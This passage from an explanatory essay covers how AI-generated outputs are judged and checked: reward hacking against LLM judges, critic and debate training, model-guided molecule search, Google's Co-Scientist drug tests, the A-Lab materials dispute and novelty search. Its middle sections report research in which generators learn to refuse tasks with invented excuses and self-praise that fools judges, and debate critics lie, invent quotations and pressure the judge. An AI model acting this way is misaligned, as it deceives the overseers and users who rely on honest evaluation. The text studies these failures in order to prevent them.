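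Even a judge that passes both tests has been tested only on answers collected in advance, and training changes the answers a generator produces. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization pushes the generator towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where the link between score and quality is weakest.

### A judge used for training

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters. They needed a standard that could grade many thousands of responses, so they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as their "gold-standard judge" and treated its verdicts as the truth. It scored about 164,000 responses to ordinary user requests, and they trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on these scores.

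Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first, which most of them learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small generators for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge graded the generators' responses to 1,000 new requests to check whether the training scores still reflected the quality of the responses.

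The table shows how closely each judge agrees with the gold standard on fixed responses, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed responses | Generators trained against it, according to the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
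| 8 billion, reasoning not learned by imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High scores |

A judge's agreement on fixed responses did not predict whether it would lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement did, while the one with almost the lowest did not seem to. Most generators trained against judges without reasoning eventually got the maximum score of 9 while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for moving too far from the original generator didn't prevent it.

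The responses cast doubt on the two successes. The generators' gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from one of these generators, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. In all of them, the generator declined the task, made up a reason for doing so, and added text endorsing its own response. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores. The team rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

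The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard is a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama generator scored 89.6% in creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another version, trained with a pairwise judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It had learned a related strategy that led GPT-4.1 to penalize the baseline's response for ignoring requirements that the user had never set.

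Generators trained with judges that had learned to reason by imitating the gold-standard judge fooled that judge as well. One likely reason is that the small judges copied its blind spots along with its reasoning, so a response that fooled them also fooled it, though the study did not test this directly. The study's generators were small, and the other two generators did not match the Llama model's results. But a second, stronger judge, the obvious safeguard, approved worthless responses, and the team discovered this only by reading them.

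Whitehouse and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on responses from the generator it would later score, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A larger model had labelled these responses as correct or incorrect. They then trained the generator on mathematics problems whose answers simple rules can't check, with the judge scoring its responses without reference answers. The generator averaged 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.0% when trained with a conventional reward model. This gain is real because the benchmarks have known answers, but the judge's size may explain part of it, since the reward model had only 8 billion parameters. The generator's win rates on open-ended requests also rose, but judge models decide those wins, and the results on Arena-Hard show that such wins can mean little.

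### Which flaw a generator finds first

Developers who test a judge often find several kinds of bad response that it accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether developers can predict which of these flaws a generator will exploit. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct answer, which should be easy. They tested 14 known types of response that contain no mathematical work, and one judge wrongly accepted one of these types on 90% of the problems.

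A generator can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply these two rates by each other and by the 256 responses in each training step, and call the result *exposure*. In one run, the generator produced one type of exploit in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The generator produced another type in only 0.6% of its responses, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The first exploit had the higher exposure, about 3.3 accepted responses per step compared with 1.4, and it prevailed as expected, even though the judge was more vulnerable to the second.

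The generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced these exploits by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. The team therefore mixed exploits into the examples used to prepare it, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% for each type. They then trained it for 300 steps with the judge as its only source of reward. Every ten steps, it answered 100 test problems twice, and the team counted the wrong answers that used an exploit and that the judge accepted. They recorded exploitation when the share of such answers for one type rose at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests.

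Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, all among the 21 that combined hard problems with a prepared generator. It did not occur in the 12 runs on easy problems or in the three runs in which the generator had seen no exploits. The team made the exploits far more common than they would otherwise be, so these are not natural rates.

The type with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in all 12 runs. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the type the generator produced most often in only 2. In six more runs, the team added only two types, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded its predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right type every time. Exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, somewhat earlier than predicted but within the stated range. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.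 In the main runs, the winning exploit needed 234 to 804 accepted responses to take hold, about 1% or less of the responses in a run.

The judge's ordinary accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether the generator would exploit it. Of two related judges, one was right on 97.9% of the generator's normal answers and the other on 93.3%. With hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

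Hard problems are riskier because the training method rewards a response for doing better than the others in its group. The generator writes eight responses to each problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response gets a weight of √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q) in the training update. This is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% and 0.7 if it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only accepted response, so it gets a large weight. The risk is greatest on unsolved problems, where there may be no genuine solution to reward alongside the exploit.

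Blocking one exploit doesn't solve the problem. In two runs, the team blocked the type that had won before, and another took over only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs with a blocked type, but it predicts only the first exploit to take over. In some runs, a type that the judge accepted more often replaced that exploit later.

This method lets a developer compare known flaws before an expensive training run, but it requires a list of flaws, and a larger generator may find unlisted ones. The judges in the study also had the correct answers. A judge of an unsolved problem doesn't, so it can be wrong in more ways.

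### A critic that names one flaw

In RLAC, a method from Wu and colleagues, a generator writes a response and a second model, the critic, names the criterion that the response is most likely to violate. A separate checker tests only that criterion. If the response fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep learning, so the critic has to find new weaknesses as the generator fixes the old ones.

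The method avoids weighting the criteria because a response counts as correct only if it meets all of them. A biography with 49 true statements and one false one would have an average score of 98%, but this method counts it as incorrect. Checking one statement at random would find the error only 2% of the time. A critic that can predict where such errors tend to occur can find it much more often, and the checker still has to look up only one statement.

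In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and a program called FactScore compared their statements with Wikipedia. The table shows the share of statements FactScore found to be true in biographies of people not used in training.

| Training method | True statements | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 72.3% | – |
| Check every statement | 86.7% | about 439,000 |
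| RLAC | 88.9% | about 77,000 |

RLAC got a slightly better result with less than a fifth of the checks. But FactScore supplied both the reward and the final grade, so any mistake it makes consistently would not show up in these numbers. The method that checks every statement has the same advantage, so the comparison between the two is fair.

For code, the critic proposes a test case that the program may fail. With 2,000 training problems, RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. A method that ran a fixed set of tests reached 52.3 with about 22,000 problems. Training with a reward model lowered the score to 49.1.

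Wu and colleagues also tested a critic that stopped learning. On the coding task, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. On biographies by a smaller model, 82.5% of statements were true with the frozen critic, compared with 81.7% with the learning one. The generator achieved the higher share by making fewer claims, which a score that counts only errors rewards. Its biographies contained about 18 true statements each instead of 22.

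The checker matters even more than the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of true statements fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. RLAC therefore helps only if somebody can test the flaw the critic names. A program can look for a cited paper in a database or try a proposed counterexample, but it can't test the complaint that a theory is shallow. And since a critic only looks for flaws, a useless candidate can pass every check.

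### Debate before a weaker judge

If no checker exists, a judge model has to decide whether the critic is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a generator with rewards from a judge model. In their version of debate, a generator solves a problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

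A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both the generator and the critic, and was trained in both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. This setup imitates a future in which people or older models supervise more capable AI systems. The judge solved about 66% of the problems correctly on its own. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

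The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. The team withheld the answers from the judge and the training process, and used them only for measurement, except when setting an upper limit. For that, the team trained another copy of the generator with the true answers as the reward. In the baseline, the same judge scored solutions without a critic.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
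|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, which is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with the critic stayed at its peak, though it took longer to get there. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than a two-point gain would indicate.

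The team also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The percentage of correct verdicts would be misleading, because a judge that accepted every solution would be right about 75% of the time. The correlation fell steadily when the judge worked alone, but stayed stable much longer with a critic.

In the baseline, the generator learned to add comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written analysis also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debates, the generator did not learn to write such comments, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

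Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain the critic's role in a companion post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. After training, the developers keep only the generator's first response and discard the rest of the debate. The critic is like a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. It may even lie, as long as its pressure improves the generator's first response.

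The critic also learned to fool the judge. It used bold type and capital letters and demanded a verdict in its favour. With no length limit, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The team had to limit its critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also admit that a short limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

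Another experiment suggests that the judge limits how well the critic learns. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it was trained on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could recognize errors, but the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

Other remedies did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose between them on grounds other than correctness. So although comparisons are steady, training can still exploit them. A critic that didn't learn alongside the generator did no better than the judge alone, which is consistent with RLAC's results with a frozen critic.

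Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and others. Accuracy rose there too, but the critic exploited the judge with false objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and others to limit its reasoning artificially. This may be right, but so far only one of the two experiments shows that debate reduces reward hacking.

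### From mathematics to questions without answers

The training never used the answers, so a developer could easily run the same debate on a question that has none. The measurements did need the answers. Without them, the team might have mistaken the baseline's rising rewards for progress.

It is less clear whether the benefit would carry over to unsolved problems. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, so it often had a way to check what the debaters told it. A judge of unsolved problems would not have that check. In the closest test, the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the weakened judge was quickly fooled. A critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy with a critic, but the weakened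 judge's verdicts still got worse as training went on.

In these debates, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. A simple program could catch the invented quotations by searching the solution for them, which would bring some of RLAC's checking into the debate, but other bluffs can't be checked by a program.

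Mathematics also gives the honest side an advantage. If the critic points to a false step, a careful judge can check that step and see the error. Two models arguing over whether a research question is interesting may have nothing comparable to point to. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that plausible or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when the debate is not about an objective truth. They list value judgments and ambiguous correctness among the areas where the results may differ.

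The experiment may have made the judge's job harder than necessary by asking whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so after finding a fault, the judge had to work out the answer for itself. For an unsolved problem, the developer could instead ask whether the argument holds, and one real gap would show that it doesn't. Debate should be more useful for this kind of question, as long as the critic can find the gap. But the generator and critic were the same model, like Aletheia's solver and checker, and an error that neither notices won't come up in the debate.

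The base rate of correct solutions could also be much lower. After training, the generator solved about three-quarters of the problems, but for unsolved problems the share may be close to zero. Most candidates the judge accepts could then be bad, as with the molecules.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose to test debate on tasks without clear answers by using the scores of a stronger judge, not used in training, in place of the truth. Liu and colleagues used the same design, and their stronger judge gave high scores to responses that refused to do the task. The test would be more convincing if people also read a sample of the highest-scoring responses. A hundred were plenty in that study because every response used the same trick. If only 1% of responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Readers will recognize an absurd refusal at once, but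 an expert may need several days to find a subtle gap in a technical argument.

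## When only a laboratory experiment can decide

It takes a laboratory test, not debate, to settle whether a new molecule binds to a protein. The test may take weeks, and in that time a generator can propose thousands more molecules. Laboratories therefore often evaluate candidates in two stages. A fast predictor, such as a simulation or a statistical model, ranks all the candidates, and an experiment tests the few that the laboratory has the resources to test. The laboratory then uses the results to update the predictor before the next round.

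In the earlier example, the chemist used the binding program only to filter molecules. If the chemist also uses the experimental results to improve the program's predictions, they have to consider how much they can learn from each test, and the molecule with the highest predicted score may not be the best one to test.

### Which candidate to test

A useful predictor gives two numbers for each candidate: a predicted value and an uncertainty, which is how far off the prediction is likely to be. The *upper-confidence rule* combines them:

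priority = predicted value + k × uncertainty

The researcher chooses the multiplier k. If k is 0, the rule ignores uncertainty. The larger k is, the more tests go to candidates that nobody knows much about.

Suppose a chemist has three molecules and can run only one test. The test is accurate, and the chemist will then develop whichever molecule looks best. Each molecule's true value follows a normal distribution centered on its predicted value, with the prediction's uncertainty as the standard deviation.

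| Molecule | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Priority with k = 1 | Average gain from testing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 72 | 0.02 |
| B | 66 | 5 | 71 | 0.6 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80 | 4.0 |

The rule picks C, although C has the lowest predicted value. Without any test, the chemist would develop A and expect a value of 70. Testing A almost never changes that decision. Testing C has a 31% chance of revealing a value above 70, and in those cases C's value averages about 83. Otherwise, the chemist can still develop A. Testing C therefore raises the expected value of the final choice from 70 to 74. Another common rule, *expected improvement*, ranks candidates by a similar average gain, measured from the best result so far.

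Developing C without testing it would be a mistake, because its expected value is only 60. C's uncertainty is useful only because the test can resolve it and A remains available. The choice also depends on k, since the rule picks A if k is below about 0.56.

The test result also changes the predictions for other molecules. Suppose C's measured value is 80, which is 20 more than predicted. A fourth molecule, D, had a predicted value of 58 and an uncertainty of 20. Because D closely resembles C, the predictor assigns their values a correlation of 0.8. D's prediction then rises by 0.8 × 20 = 16 points to 74, and its uncertainty falls to 12. A *Gaussian process*, a standard type of predictor for this purpose, adjusts all candidates at once according to their similarity to the ones already tested. The adjustments can be wrong if the similarity measure is poor, since a small change to a molecule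 can destroy its binding.

### A language model guided by test results

A Gaussian process can rank molecules but can't invent them. A language model can, but it favours molecules that look plausible, and this may have little to do with how well they bind. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, combine the two in a loop:

1. The language model proposes a pool of candidates, with the earlier results in its prompt.
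2. A Gaussian process, fitted to all results so far, gives each candidate a priority that takes uncertainty into account.
3. The system evaluates the candidate with the highest priority, or draws one at random with better odds for higher priorities. In the random version, the odds are proportional to e^(η × priority). If η is 1, one extra point of priority makes a candidate 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.
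4. The result goes into both the Gaussian process and the next prompt. If progress stalls, the language model widens the search, for example by adding a new design variable.

Yu and colleagues split the difference in value between the best possible candidate and the one the system picks into two parts. Suppose the best molecule that exists has a value of 100, the best one the language model might propose has a value of 85, and the system picks one with a value of 80. The 15 points between 100 and 85 are a *discovery gap*, which better selection can't close. The other 5 points are lost because the system didn't pick the best molecule the model might propose.

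The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the system edits a program that trains a small language model for five minutes, and the score is the trained model's prediction error. In the second, it designs a loop of about 11 amino acids that helps an antibody attach to its target. There are about 200 trillion possible loops, and the system can evaluate only 200 for each of five targets. In the third, it designs molecules against KRAS G12D, a protein involved in cancer. It has two scores to maximize and is limited to 80 evaluations.

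| Task | Compared with a language model alone | Compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Error fell 2.4 times as far | Beat the best earlier results on a public leaderboard |
| Antibody loop | Binding energy 18.2% better | About equal to AntBO, a method built for this task |
| Molecules | Combined measure of the two scores 62.4% higher | 63.1% higher than standard Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process without a language model |

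The first comparison depends on which language-model run is used as the baseline. Starting from an error of 1.007, the baseline stopped improving at about 0.977 after roughly 255 experiments, while the new system reached 0.934, a reduction 2.4 times as large. But Yu and colleagues also report a run with a language model alone that reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments. If that run started from the same error, the new system's reduction was only about 1.4 times as large.

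On the training task, choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value worked well early on but levelled off at a worse result than either rule that considers uncertainty. The upper-confidence rule did best. The three-molecule example would lead us to expect this, but with small pools of molecules, a plain average of the two predicted scores beat a more elaborate rule that took uncertainty into account.

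The antibody task showed the discovery gap in practice. When the language model wrote the loops itself, five at a time, adding the Gaussian process improved the results only slightly. The results matched AntBO's only when the model instead described a region to search and another program drew a much larger pool of loops from it.

None of the three tasks involved a laboratory. The five-minute training run does measure what the first task is about, but the antibody scores come from a simulator, and the molecule scores come from a neural network and a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. In a real drug project, these programs would be the inexpensive first stage. The results show that the method can find high simulated scores with few evaluations, but they don't show how many of the molecules would bind. Yu and colleagues leave laboratory tests to future work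 and list exploiting the predictor's errors as one of the risks.

### How a simulated failure can bury a candidate

A bad prediction may never be corrected if the system treats it as a result. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes how this could happen. Suppose a simulation gives a molecule a low score, and the system records this in its memory as evidence that the molecule failed. A language model that reads the record before each new round will tend to avoid the molecule, and each repetition makes the judgment look more established. Because nobody tests the molecule, no measurement ever contradicts the record. An undeserved high score wastes an experiment, but the experiment reveals the error.

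The upper-confidence rule offers some protection, but only if the memory includes the uncertainty. The rule can still choose molecule C for a test if its entry is "60, plus or minus 20, simulated", but an entry of just "failed" gives it no estimate or uncertainty to use. In the system built by Yu and colleagues, the Gaussian process learns only from candidates that the evaluator has assessed, but the language model's prompt may also include predictions for the others.

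Ding's remedy has three parts. First, where simulations are not yet reliable, results that a computer can easily regenerate should stay out of long-term memory by default, because a better simulation can recompute them later. If a result influenced a decision, the system should keep it, along with its source and the version of the program that produced it. Rejecting a molecule is also a decision, so the low score that led to it may stay on file, but the file should identify the score as a prediction by a particular program and not as a failed experiment.

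Second, the system should choose each candidate and its test together, instead of sending every candidate through the same simulation. If a molecule does well in simulation but nobody knows whether it can be made, the next step is to try to make it. If no reliable simulation exists, the candidate should go straight to the laboratory. Ding cites research showing that a cheap but unreliable check can raise the total cost of a search.

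Third, researchers should use laboratory measurements to correct the predictor. If it keeps overestimating one class of molecules, they can recalibrate it with measurements from that class, then test the new version on measurements they held out. Protein design shows the need for this. Ding notes that in one study, a large share of the designs that scored well with the structure predictor AlphaFold 3 were false positives. Flexible antibody loops, the kind of candidate in Yu and colleagues' second task, are especially hard for such predictors.

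Ding wants laboratories to record far more real failures. In one study he cites, a model trained on old laboratory records, including failed experiments, recommended conditions for making crystals. Its conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by human experts. Even a measured failure needs context to interpret, because an antibody that gives no binding signal may bind weakly, or the cells may have produced too little of it to detect.

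*Scaling Science* is a proposal for a network of automated laboratories, and it doesn't measure how often stored predictions bury good candidates.

### Drugs proposed by Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist went through both stages, with human experts in between. Its AI agents, built on the Gemini model, propose hypotheses, criticize and revise them, and rank them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* described the system in a February 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the final version in May 2026.

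In one test, the system looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts reviewed the 30 highest-ranked proposals and chose five drugs based on how they might act on the disease: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

A second test concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that help switch genes on and off, and drugs that act on them. The researchers tested the drugs on small clusters of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that drugs for two of the three chosen targets reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. In *AI-assisted Drug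 Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025), who ran the experiments, report testing 14 drugs, including the three that Co-Scientist recommended.

| Disease | Top-ranked proposals the experts saw | Chosen by experts and tested | Worked in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Liver fibrosis | 15 | 3 | 2 |

These are high success rates for drug hypotheses, but the samples are tiny. Three successes in five tests are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The base rate is also unknown. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, and binimetinib was already in use against melanoma.

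Because experts picked the drugs to test, it is hard to judge the AI's ranking. They may have picked the best drugs from a mediocre list, or the list may have been so good that any five would have done as well. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to test some drugs drawn at random from the 30, and some that the system had ranked low.

A laboratory success is still a proxy for a treatment that helps patients. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the leukaemia test supports the claim that selected candidates were active against tumour cells in specific cell lines, with experts guiding the tests, but not the claim that Co-Scientist discovered new leukaemia treatments. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that the hypotheses were mostly as simple as "this drug will work for that". A few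 weeks of laboratory work can test such a hypothesis, whereas some theories took decades to confirm.

### The A-Lab and its 41 new materials

People chose the drugs in the Co-Scientist tests, but the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, automated nearly everything, including reading the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of materials that computer calculations predict to be stable.

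Robots mixed powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. The X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in the powder's crystals, producing a pattern of peaks at angles characteristic of the crystal structure. Machine-learning models predicted which crystals were present. Software then checked the prediction by *Rietveld refinement*, which calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise, it chose another recipe based on what had formed.

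In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. They examined all 43 products that the original paper reported, including seven with less than 50% of the target and two that had needed human help. Of the 36 full successes, 35 had at least one of four problems, and some had several:

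| Problem | Number of the 36 successes |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but was already known | 3 |

The most common problem involves atoms of different elements that can occupy the same places in a crystal. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have its magnesium and nickel atoms in a regular arrangement, which would produce extra diffraction peaks, including one near 21°, which the measured pattern lacks. The pattern instead fits a crystal in which magnesium and nickel are randomly mixed. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

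X-rays sometimes can hardly distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony has nearly the same pattern as a known disordered one. Even a perfect fit between the measured and predicted patterns could not have shown that the A-Lab had made something new. Leeman and colleagues note that the known compound is related to the pigment Naples Yellow, variants of which the ancient Egyptians used.

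The automated analysis looked for evidence of the target but didn't do enough to rule out known materials that could explain the same peaks. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to make that comparison, and that if known materials explain the pattern adequately, there is no reason to assume a new one. Their own fits are limited because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim their alternative explanations are definitive.

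Szymanski and colleagues responded in an *Author Correction* (2026) that they had used "new" to mean new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. The manual analysis confirmed 36 of these, and the team now describes the other four as inconclusive.

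The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, therefore reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%. Its title no longer includes the word "novel", although a summary line on the PubMed Central copy still mentions 41 novel compounds out of 58. The paper also counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. By that standard, a known random mixture of magnesium and nickel can be a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call it a known material. The correction withdraws the claim of discovery but defends the claim that the robots usually made the intended material. The two groups still seem to disagree about the quality of some fits. Leeman and colleagues called half of them very poor, while Szymanski and colleagues say that all 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily, but only when the target is included.

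The original team confirmed 36 of the 40 compounds, which suggests that the automated reading was fairly good at recognizing the main product, although this check was not independent. The reading was not designed to determine whether a product was new to science. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes and stopped working on a target once the software reported that a product contained more than 50% of it. A false positive therefore ended the search for a working recipe, much as a stored false negative can end the search for a good molecule.

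Software for reading diffraction patterns has since improved. *Dara* (2025) introduced a program that considers several combinations of materials for one pattern and ranks them by how well they fit. The A-Lab used it for a dataset of 1,035 samples described in *The Precursor Genome* (2026). A small fraction of the possible materials still could not be identified reliably, partly because the two reference databases don't contain every material and real crystals often differ from their documented forms.

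Researchers still check the software's conclusions. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (November 2026), a study of the temperatures at which powders react, human experts evaluated Dara's analysis of the A-Lab's patterns. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which compares language models' judgments with 240 real syntheses, used a different program for the first analysis. A diffraction specialist then reviewed every result and compared it with alternative explanations of the same pattern, as Leeman and colleagues had recommended.

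## Searching for novelty when there is no target

A chemist who tests whether molecules bind to a protein has a target and can score each molecule by how close it comes. But following such a score can lead a search into a dead end, and for some problems nobody knows enough to define a score. Some researchers therefore select candidates that differ from everything tried before. This widens the search, but a separate test has to determine whether any of the new candidates are good.

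### A maze with a misleading score

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) demonstrates the problem with a simulated robot in a maze. Each candidate is a small neural network that steers the robot using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out. In the harder of two mazes, the direct route leads to a dead end near the goal, and a robot stuck there gets a high score. The correct route first leads away from the goal, so a network that steers the robot partway along it scores worse, and the loop tends to discard that network.

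*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares pursuing an objective directly to struggling with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they have to push their fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse. The paper calls such intermediate steps *stepping stones* and argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to identify its stepping stones in advance.

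Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the distance to the goal:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour, in this case the place where the robot ends up.
2. Compare this with the behaviour of the other current candidates and of an archive of earlier ones.
3. Make the next candidates by randomly changing the most novel ones.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.

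The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k

Suppose k is 3. A robot that ends up in a crowded corner, at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 3. One that ends up in an empty part of the maze, at distances of 20, 25 and 30, has a novelty of 25 and is much more likely to produce offspring, even if it is farther from the goal. In the experiments, k was 15.

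Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. The methods differed only in how they selected candidates.

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, the distance score was no more useful than random selection. Even in the medium maze, it needed about three times as many evaluations as novelty search. *Surprise search*, a related method, rewards candidates whose behaviour differs from what was predicted from earlier generations. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), surprise search succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and the distance score in none.

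Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to make the distance score misleading, so the counts don't show how often real problems have this difficulty. Novelty search also needs someone to choose which differences in behaviour matter. When they described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, two robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A coarse description did less harm if it kept distant places separate. With the maze divided into only 16 squares, novelty search still worked but took about three times as long.

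### MAP-Elites

Novelty search has no reason to improve a solution once it has found one. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, looks for candidates that are both varied and good. One of their examples is a search for drugs, with effectiveness as the measure of quality and size and cost as the features that should vary. The method works as follows:

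1. The user divides each feature into ranges. Ten ranges of size and ten of cost make a grid of 100 cells.
2. The program generates some random molecules, measures the quality and features of each, and puts it in the matching cell. If several molecules belong in the same cell, only the best one stays.
3. The program picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of its molecule.
4. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell. The copy goes in if the cell is empty or if the copy is better than the molecule already there.
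5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a large, cheap molecule scores 40 for quality and its cell is empty, while a small, expensive one scores 85 and its cell already holds a molecule that scores 90. The program keeps the first and discards the second. A loop that kept only the highest scores would do the opposite. The molecule that scores 40 may be a stepping stone, because a changed copy of it can belong in a different cell and outscore the molecule there. A grid could also have kept the family of hexagon packings that looked worse at first but included the best one.

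Some cells may stay empty because no molecule has that combination of size and cost. Filling the others takes a lot of work. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) say in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, which makes it hard to use when every evaluation is a laboratory test.

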